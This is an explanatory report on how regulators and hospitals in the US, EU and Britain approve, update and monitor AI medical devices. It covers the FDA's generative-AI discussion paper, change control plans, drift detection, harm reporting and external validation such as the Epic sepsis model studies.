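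Filing this information would not authorise the model for medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported.

The scheme's weakness is that developers have little reason to take part. Medicine is a small part of the business for a company that sells a general-purpose model to many industries, and disclosure could prompt awkward questions. The FDA acknowledges this and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Device makers could refuse to buy from developers that do not submit one, but a small device maker may have few suppliers to choose from.

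### Questions about agents

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they carry out a series of steps and may use other software. A mistake in one step can also affect the next. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete a ten-step task correctly only about 82% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

The FDA proposes no separate rules for AI agents, but it asks whether they need extra testing or oversight when they act on their own, use outside tools or leave fewer chances for human review. The benchmarks for agents would cover whether they plan within safe limits, detect when a tool has failed and wait for a person's approval before doing something irreversible. Some agents would not be medical devices. An agent that only books appointments probably would not be one, but an agent that decides which patients need an appointment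 first might be.

### UpDoc and the first patient-facing language model

The FDA cleared a product from UpDoc on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) route. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared device with a language model that talks to patients. But in September 2026 a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI.

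Both statements may be defensible, because UpDoc uses a language model to talk to the patient and fixed instructions, approved by a physician, to govern the treatment. Innolitics describes the product as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". A deterministic protocol always gives the same result for the same information.

Suppose a doctor's instructions are to raise a patient's insulin by two units if the morning blood sugar stays above a set level for three days. The language model would prompt the patient for the readings and extract them from the replies, even rambling ones. Ordinary software would then apply the doctor's rule, so the language model could not add ten units on its own.

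The government could leave UpDoc out if it counts only devices in which generative AI produces the medical output. The spokesperson did not explain in the statement how the department counts. In August, MedTech Dive had reported more cautiously that most authorised AI devices do not use generative AI.

This design makes a product much easier to test. A company can check every branch of a short set of instructions, and it can test the language model on a narrower task, such as recording readings correctly. The design also makes comparison with an older device more plausible. But the language model can still cause harm. If it records a blood sugar of 118 as 180, the fixed rule will produce the wrong dose. Tighter limits on the model, meant to protect patients, also reduce the open-ended help that makes generative AI attractive.

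Some generative features reach patients without FDA review. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative feature that uses people's readings to make wellness recommendations. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is also letting some companies gather evidence while patients use their products, through a pilot it announced in December 2025 called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). Participating companies can supply certain digital devices before the FDA has authorised them, but must collect data on how patients fare. The FDA planned to choose about ten makers in each of four areas, including heart and metabolic disease, muscle and joint problems, and mental health. TEMPO is linked to a Medicare programme that pays for improvements in patients' health.

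Limbic, the company that offers therapy by phone, is participating. Its product is a good test of the idea because a benchmark can check whether a reply sounds appropriate but not whether someone feels less depressed after two months. TEMPO could provide that information much sooner than a conventional trial.

The quality of the evidence will depend on whom the companies compare their patients with. People often seek therapy when they feel worst, and many would improve somewhat without it. If Limbic's patients get better, the company will need to compare them with similar people who did not use the product to show that the therapy was the reason. Patients in the pilot also take on a risk that device law normally requires a company to address before sale, so they should know that the FDA has not yet authorised the product.

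### Responses to the paper

The public comment period ended on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Groups representing doctors and other providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is persuasive for faults in the model, which a clinic cannot examine, but less so for mistakes in how a hospital uses the product. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive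 that companies should keep their products working well but do not always do so. She also expects hospitals to vet what they buy.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that software has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of particular tasks, such as collecting a patient's history or recognising when to call for help. The FDA already ties its tests to a product's intended use, so the practical difference may be small. But patients who hear that a chatbot has passed a "competency" assessment inspired by doctors' training may still trust it on subjects that nobody tested.

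Specialists in device law have questioned whether the FDA has the authority to carry out all its ideas. Lenz thought the proposals for testing before sale fit the existing system, but those for control after sale may need new powers. Those powers matter because the FDA is considering accepting less certainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also noted that the FDA had not settled whether Congress would have to act. The Chamber argued that the grid should not decide a device's class or route to market, because existing law already governs both.

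After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, industry and doctors disagreed about how the agency should regulate generative AI. The trade association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

Uncertainty about the FDA's requirements gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that many are concentrating on administrative tools and other products outside device law until the agency clarifies them. But Aidoc is already developing a generative product for FDA review, and its chief executive, Elad Walach, called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

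Some patient advocates want the FDA to look beyond medical devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, called for more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The discussion paper covers only medical devices, so its tests would not apply to a general-purpose chatbot like those in the British study, however many people asked it for medical advice.

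## Updating and monitoring a device after release

A regulator approves the version of a device that the maker tested, but its model may need updates to stay accurate. If the maker updates it freely, patients receive software that no regulator has examined. If the maker has to wait for permission each time, hospitals may keep using a version that no longer suits their patients.

A device's performance can also drift, or change over time, because of changes in patients, equipment, medical practice or the underlying model. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it had begun to give spurious alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues attributed these alerts to changes in the hospital's patients caused by COVID-19.

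Retraining a model on newer records does not always help. When a model that predicts deaths works well, doctors save some of the patients it warns them about. If the maker then retrains the model on those patients' records, it learns that people like them tend to survive. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023) and found that one round of retraining cut the specificity of such models by 9% to 39%. Regulators therefore have a good reason to review updates before patients depend on them.

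In the United States, a maker normally has to apply again if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June. The median time from receipt to decision was 170.5 days for an ordinary 510(k) application and 29 days for a Special 510(k), a shorter application for certain changes to a maker's own device. Lunit used a Special 510(k) to change its mammography model, and Imeka used one to extend its brain-scan software to adolescents. The FDA can therefore review some fairly large changes quickly, but a company that wanted to release an update every month would have an application pending almost all the time.

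### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker get permission for updates in advance. The maker submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on what they should contain. A plan has three parts, illustrated here with examples for an imaginary program that reads mammograms.

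| Part | What the maker sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it | Retrain the model to raise its sensitivity; accept images from a second make of scanner |
| Modification protocol | The data, the retraining method, the tests and pass marks, and how updates will reach users | Test each new version on 5,000 mammograms kept apart from the training data; release it only if neither sensitivity nor specificity has fallen |
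| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls the risks | Training on the new scanner's images could reduce accuracy on the old one, so test both |

Suppose the program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. A year after clearance, the maker retrains it and runs the tests in the protocol. If sensitivity has risen to 92% and specificity is unchanged, the maker can release the new version, document the results and tell users what has changed. If specificity has dropped to 87%, the new version fails the protocol. The maker cannot release it under the plan, even if it thinks the extra cancers found are worth the extra false alarms, and would have to put that argument to the FDA in a new application.

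A plan cannot change what the device is for, so the maker could not use one to turn the mammogram reader into a tool that predicts cancer five years ahead. The FDA also expects a limited number of specific changes, so a promise to "improve performance as new data become available" would be too vague. A plan can cover updates that the software makes automatically and changes that adapt the program to an individual hospital. Local updates may suit each hospital better, but they leave the maker with many slightly different products to test and monitor.

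If another company uses an updated device as its 510(k) predicate, the law requires it to compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Without this rule, a chain of comparisons could include versions that the FDA had never reviewed.

These plans suit image readers and risk predictors much better than generative AI. A maker can describe in advance how it will add support for a new scanner, but it can hardly describe the effects of a foundation model that another company has not yet built. It could promise to rerun every benchmark before switching foundation models, but that would protect patients only if the benchmarks covered what had changed and the supplier kept the old model running in the meantime.

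Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggested that the plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve. Few makers have one so far. Of the 86 authorisations that Innolitics counted, 12 (14%) mentioned a plan. The share among all AI devices on the market is probably lower, because the FDA authorised many of them before the law changed. A plan also doesn't shorten the first review, and the maker has to decide which changes it will want before seeing the device in ordinary use.

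Article 43 of the EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but if the system continues to learn after sale, this does not include changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment. The Act gives much less detail than the FDA does about what the maker must document. It also does not replace the approval of changes under the Medical Device Regulation, so a change that the AI Act exempts could still need a notified body's agreement until the two laws are better aligned. The Act's rule will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

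### What makers and hospitals can measure

A plan's tests use data that the maker has collected, while monitoring can measure several aspects of how the device performs on current patients.

| Measure | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The patients' ages, or the make of scanner | A change may have no effect on accuracy |
| Outputs | The share of scans that the software flags | The share can stay the same while accuracy falls |
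| Clinicians' responses | How often doctors overrule the software | Doctors may agree with its mistakes |
| Accuracy | The share of confirmed cancers that the software flagged | Some diagnoses arrive years later |

Accuracy matters most, but the other measures are available immediately and are useful as warnings. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the program suddenly flags twice as many women, somebody should investigate that week. These other measures are much less useful for detecting a gradual loss of sensitivity. In the earlier example of 1,000 women, of whom 10 had cancer, the software flagged 108. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would flag 107.

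Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues found in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) that tracking a model's performance alone was a poor way to detect changes in the input data, and that detection depended heavily on the number of patients. A hospital would therefore need to monitor both the inputs and the model's accuracy, and would need someone able to interpret an alarm about one when the other looks normal.

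An alarm is only useful if the maker and the hospital have already agreed how to respond. They might investigate when sensitivity appears to drop below a set level, return to two human readers if the drop is confirmed, and switch the software off if it continues. The FDA has not set such levels. In 2025 it asked the public which measures, data sources and triggers for reassessment to use, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explained.

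### How long it takes to notice a fall from 90% to 80%

Suppose the sensitivity of software that reads mammograms has fallen from 90% to 80%. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the software detects, so a hospital can measure the drop only from the results of women who have cancer. Among 20 such women, the software should miss about two at 90% sensitivity and about four at 80%. But even at 90%, it would often miss four by chance, so the hospital cannot conclude much from four misses.

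The hospital needs a rule that seldom raises a false alarm. Each of the three rules in the table has about a 4% chance of raising the alarm when sensitivity is still 90%. The small hospital screens 2,000 women a year and the large programme screens 50,000. In both, 7 women in every 1,000 have cancer, about the rate in the Swedish trial, so the small hospital has 14 cases a year and the large programme has 350.

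| Confirmed cancers | Raise the alarm at | Chance of noticing the fall | Wait at the small hospital | Wait in the large programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 misses | 37% | 17 months | 3 weeks |
| 70 | 12 misses | 77% | 5 years | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 16 misses | 87% | 7 years | 15 weeks |

The small hospital would need about five years of cases to have a good chance of noticing that the software misses twice as many cancers as before. If the maker released a new version every year, the hospital would see only 14 cancers per version and would probably never find out which one caused the extra misses.

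These figures are optimistic because they depend on the hospital eventually learning about every cancer. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the software, whose sensitivity has fallen to 80%, misses 20 of them. Radiologists spot 10 of those 20, and the other 10 women get a clear result. The hospital knows of 90 cancers, of which the software flagged 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 89%. Before the fall, it would have appeared to be 95%. The hospital therefore has to detect a drop from 95% to 89%, which takes well over 100 known cases, or at least eight years.

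Some of the missing cancers will turn up later as interval cancers, but that may take two years, and the woman may go to a different hospital. The problem gets worse if radiologists come to rely on the software, because they will catch fewer of its mistakes and it will appear to perform better.

Hospitals can detect a fall in performance much sooner if they pool their results. Together, 100 hospitals of this size would have 70 cancers in less than three weeks, although they would still have to wait for the late diagnoses. Among those 70, the software would have missed about seven more cancers than it should have. If each hospital waited for its own 70 cases, the software would miss about 700 more than it should across all the hospitals. Pooling works less well when the fall affects only a few hospitals, since good results elsewhere can hide it. Somebody also has to collect the data, and the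 maker, although it supplies every hospital, usually does not have the patients' later diagnoses.

### Who has to monitor

European law gives makers the main duty to monitor their devices after sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation, they must actively collect information about devices in use. Makers of devices in class IIa or above must also write safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa and at least every year for higher classes. Britain has had similar rules since June 2025. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, hospitals will also have to monitor AI devices according to the maker's instructions, and stop using a device and tell the maker if they think it presents a risk.

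American makers must investigate complaints and report certain harms, but most do not have to measure whether a cleared device remains accurate. The FDA can order a maker to run a surveillance study of some devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health. It can also require monitoring as a special control for a type of device. No general rule of device law requires an American hospital to check its AI.

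Many hospitals do some checking anyway. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. The federal health technology office found that in 2024 about four in five such hospitals reported some evaluation or monitoring after introducing a model. Both surveys are self-reported, and a hospital that checked one model once could truthfully answer yes. They do not show how many hospitals would notice a fall in a model's performance from 90% to 80%.

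### Reports of harm

Regulators also depend on reports of individual cases. In the United States, these go into a public FDA database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In Britain, patients and clinicians can report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme.

| Who reports | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, usually within 30 days | Must report serious incidents to the MHRA, within 15 days at most |
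| Hospital | Must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days | Staff can use the Yellow Card scheme |
| Patient | Can report to the FDA | Can use the Yellow Card scheme |

Malfunction reporting works reasonably well when somebody sees the failure, as when a pump stops or a scanner overheats, but badly when both the software and the radiologist miss a tumour. The program ran normally and gave a wrong answer, as it does for one cancer in ten even at its best, so nobody has a malfunction to report.

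In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the database's records for about 950 devices and concluded that the system is not enough to assess whether AI devices are safe and effective. One of their criticisms was that it has no good way to record problems such as drift, which develop across many patients and may not show up in any single case.

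The reports also do not include how many times people used a device without trouble. Ten reports about one product and none about another could mean that the first is more dangerous, has a hundred times as many users, or has users who are more conscientious about reporting problems. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe, and regulators should not use it as a reason to ask for less monitoring.

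### Britain's National Commission

In its report of 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended that Britain rely less on a single approval and that the MHRA authorise new models in stages. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the maker would receive fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe and effective on patients. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compared this staged approach to the L-plates that learner drivers display. HTN reported that the early users would be health care providers able to show that they are ready for AI. The FDA's TEMPO pilot also supplies some devices to patients before authorisation, but the British plan would make this a regular route to market.

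The Commission proposed continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, with more regular reports on performance and a process for makers to report when it deteriorates. That would fill a gap in the present system, which responds only after an incident. The Commission also wants an improved Yellow Card scheme and a way for the public to look up safety information about a particular device. Makers that break the law could face fines.

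Under its "shared-responsibility model", makers, hospitals, clinicians and regulators would each have their own duties. Contracts between makers and hospitals would specify who controls which risks, so that front-line staff do not carry the whole burden once a product is in use. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English health care, agreed in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that no single organisation can manage these risks. But when responsibility is shared, each party may assume another is doing the work. For the mammogram reader, a contract would have to specify who matches later cancers with the software's original results and who pays for that work.

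HTN reported that 73% of those who answered the Commission's call for evidence thought the current framework was insufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on monitoring after sale. People who respond to such a call tend to have strong views, so these figures do not represent the public or the profession. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in British hospitals, said that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but he also sees data that few others do.

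Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the Commission's research, raised the most serious doubt. She said the real test would be whether the National Health Service has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. The small hospital example supports her doubt, since even excellent staff cannot get reliable results from 14 cancers a year. A national health service could pool data between hospitals more easily than most systems, but only if it pays for the necessary records and analysts.

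The government accepted the recommendations in October, and the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) then set out the first steps. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and a full timetable for all the recommendations by spring 2027. It also opened the third phase of AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox, in which companies and the regulator try out new approaches under supervision. This phase will test ways of monitoring devices after sale. The government committed only to "exploring" new pathways for staged authorisation.

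The new guidance could link updating to monitoring. In March, members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed to consider how to build monitoring into PCCPs (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI*, 2026). A regulator could, for example, let a maker release its next planned update only if the last one had performed as expected in hospitals, which would give the maker a reason to collect performance data.

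### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

Crowell & Moring noted that, for generative AI, the FDA may accept less certainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The amount of monitoring could depend on a device's risk, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

Innolitics, which advises device companies, thinks the case for this is "lopsided". A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Patients could also get a good product sooner, and the FDA would get evidence about the version people use. These are real advantages, particularly for generative AI, because no premarket test can cover every conversation.

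Innolitics also argues that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. But a regulator has to plan for manufacturers that aren't serious, and even a serious one may not look very hard for evidence that would force it to withdraw its only product.

The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the evidence is still being gathered. A trial also exposes people to an unproven product, but it limits their number, and researchers normally ask for their consent. After a general release, the number exposed depends on how fast the product sells, and even a rare fault can affect many people before anyone has analysed the data.

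Whether monitoring should replace some of the testing before sale depends largely on how soon the maker can learn that a device was wrong. A program that predicts a patient's blood sugar an hour ahead can compare its prediction with a measurement an hour later. Its maker could detect a fault within days, so monitoring might well replace some of that testing. The maker of the mammogram reader has to wait up to two years to learn whether some of its readings were right. The chest-pain chatbot's errors are even harder to detect. If it tells a man to stay at home and he dies of a heart attack, the company will see a conversation that ended normally. For products like this one, which the FDA's grid would rank as high risk, monitoring is a poor substitute for a study that follows people up.

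The exchange also needs a regulator that can act on bad results, and it is doubtful whether the FDA has enough power to do so. The agency can order a recall when a device is likely to cause serious harm, but a device that is less accurate than its maker promised may not meet that test. Taking back a clearance is also difficult. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA had to use a formal reclassification process, with public notice and comment, to undo a knee implant clearance that it considered a mistake.

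Congress gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of the 2026 budget to identify any changes in the law it needs to oversee AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended in 2024 that the FDA list such changes. Others think the FDA's existing powers are adequate.

The expiring clearances that Lee and colleagues proposed would solve part of the problem, because the FDA would not have to prove harm to end one. Before the device went on sale, the maker and the FDA would have to agree on what to measure, how many cases to collect and what result would count as failure. Otherwise, a company with disappointing data could always ask for another year.

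## Whether a system works in other hospitals and for other patients

A program can fail on its first day at a new hospital because the hospital differs from the places where the maker built and tested it. Researchers check for this through external validation, which means testing the program on patients from places or periods not used to build it. Neither American nor European device law sets a minimum number of hospitals for such tests.

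### Why performance changes between sites

People referred to a specialist hospital often have advanced disease that shows up clearly on a scan. Cases at a village clinic are earlier and harder to see, so a program can be less sensitive there than at the hospital.

A system's accuracy can also depend on the equipment. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covered 20 products approved in Japan, describes a program for finding lung nodules. Its sensitivity was fairly similar on GE scanners (65%) and Canon scanners (69%), but the number of false alarms per patient ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 depending on the manufacturer. Only three of the 20 products came with any such comparison, and none came with results for individual hospitals.

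A model that works from patients' records depends on what staff enter and when. One hospital may get a blood count from its laboratory within an hour of a patient's arrival, while another waits three hours. The records also reflect how doctors treat patients. If a model takes an order for antibiotics as a sign of infection, it will perform differently where doctors prescribe at the first suspicion than where they wait for test results.

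Models can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system and 1% of those from another, and a model could identify an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time. A model trained on both sets could therefore score well partly by identifying the hospital system. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

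### The same test in two clinics

A test can become much less useful in a new place even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose both are 90% and two clinics each test 1,000 patients. In the first clinic 20% of patients have the disease, and in the second 2% do.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Patients correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
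| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 2 of 884 (0.2%) |

A doctor in the first clinic can take a positive result as a strong sign of disease. In the second clinic, about five out of six positive results are false, and a doctor who acted on all of them would send 98 healthy people for further tests to find 18 sick ones. The test would need a specificity of about 99.2%, with the same sensitivity, for 69% of positive results there to be correct. Negative results, however, are more likely to be correct in the second clinic.

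The maker's figures hold in both places, so it has not misled anyone. But the second clinic needs to work out for itself what share of its positive results are correct, which requires knowing roughly what proportion of its patients have the disease.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues reported the best-known outside test, done at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 with whether the patient developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays (about 7%).

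Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, but they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases.

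Results differed at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. So Epic's figures may have been accurate for the hospitals where it had tested the model, but they were a poor guide to how it would perform at another hospital.

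Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, starting when each one switched to the new version. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the alert level at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

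| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four. But the cutoff score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's setting. The two-clinic example also proved too simple. Alerts were more reliable at MetroHealth than at Michigan, even though sepsis was much rarer there, because the model's much higher specificity at MetroHealth outweighed the effect of rarity, which on its own makes alerts less reliable.

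Wong and colleagues offer several likely reasons. The model seems better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops on the ward, where cases are more complicated. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, so the model could not have helped them. The researchers left these patients out, so the figures in the table somewhat overstate the model's performance.

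False alarms remain a problem. To catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, or silence some of them. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

All four health systems had also adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results do not show how it performs without that step, which a small hospital may lack the staff or past records to carry out. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first, years after researchers had shown how badly it could perform.

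### Missing results for patient groups

Image-reading software also often loses accuracy when it moves to a new hospital. Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 algorithms in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), and 70 (81%) performed worse on outside data than on the developers' own. For 42 (49%) the drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for 21 (24%) it was at least 0.10. Most of the algorithms were research projects, and companies may test more thoroughly before selling a product. But the review could include only algorithms that somebody had tested elsewhere, and developers who expect a bad result have little reason to arrange a test.

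A hospital will often find no published data on how a product performs for its own mix of patients. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) searched the public information on 903 devices. Fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations gave data by sex, and a quarter covered age groups.

Race or ethnicity is reported even less often, although this may be improving. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes an earlier study that found race or ethnicity in the FDA documents for 3.6% of 692 devices authorised up to 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that it was reported for 15.5% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and sex for 43.5%. Different researchers produced the two sets of figures, so some of the increase could come from differences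 in their methods.

Most of these figures concern who took part in the tests. They are useful, but a study can include many older women and still not show that the software fails them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 studies of radiology products. Researchers reported how many patients belonged to groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity in 392 of them, but also reported the software's results for such a group in only 77 (14% of all 545).

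A missing result does not mean the software works badly for anyone, and the FDA may have seen figures the company never published. Wong and colleagues did check the new sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group.

Some failures become visible only when someone compares groups of patients. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the program gave them lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program did not use race as an input and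 its cost predictions were accurate, so testing those predictions at more hospitals would not have exposed the fault.

### Should makers test widely, or should every hospital test?

Many researchers want evidence that a model works at a wide range of sites before anyone relies on it. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, calls external validation across diverse settings essential for confidence in a model. The maker pays for the testing once, and every customer benefits, including hospitals that couldn't run a test themselves. A maker that knows its model will be tested at twenty unfamiliar hospitals also has a reason to remove shortcuts like the one in the pneumonia models.

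Other researchers think no study can validate a model for every hospital. Van Calster and colleagues argued this in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023). *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards. Good results at many hospitals do not guarantee good results at another, as hospitals that bought the sepsis model found.

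Wide testing before release is slow and expensive, which favours large companies. It also tends to take place where researchers work. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study were large and either based at or affiliated with a university. A rural hospital could wait longer for the product and still learn little from the tests about how it would perform there.

Local testing is even harder for rural hospitals. Suppose one has 3,000 emergency visits and admissions a year, and 2% of these patients have sepsis, giving it 60 cases. If the model caught 36 of them, its sensitivity would appear to be 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 47% to 71%. If one patient in ten belonged to an ethnic minority, the hospital would have about six cases from that group, far too few to judge whether the model was fair to them.

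Local testing would also need people to do it. The national survey by Nong and colleagues found that 79% of the hospitals using predictive models got some of them from the company that supplied their record system. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those belonging to a larger health system, were more likely to test models locally. Poorer and independent hospitals were therefore more likely to rely on the supplier's assurances. Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that when the US health department asked for views on AI, the sector wanted help with evaluating tools.

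The sepsis results leave little doubt that a model's performance depends partly on the hospital, as advocates of local testing say. That doesn't mean every hospital should carry out a full study. A small hospital can reasonably check whether the software receives the right data, how many alerts it produces and whether the alert threshold suits its patients, but it has far too few cases to estimate sensitivity or compare the model's performance across ethnic groups. The maker or a group of similar hospitals would have to do that, and the tests before release would have to include some small hospitals.

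### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring by law that a system work in other hospitals and for other patients. Makers of high-risk systems will have to use representative data and take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which customers will use the systems. A company that trained its software only on data from large German hospitals would have trouble justifying sales to rural clinics in Romania, unless it could show that the differences did not matter.

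The duty depends on the product's intended purpose, however, so a company could also comply by narrowing its claims. The Act does not specify a number of sites or patients. Showing that a product works for every ethnic group may be difficult in Europe because some countries restrict the collection of data on ethnicity. The Act allows makers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, and a hospital that never recorded its patients' ethnicity has no such data to share.

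In the US, a May 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans health care providers that receive federal funds, including nearly every hospital, from using "patient care decision support tools" to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

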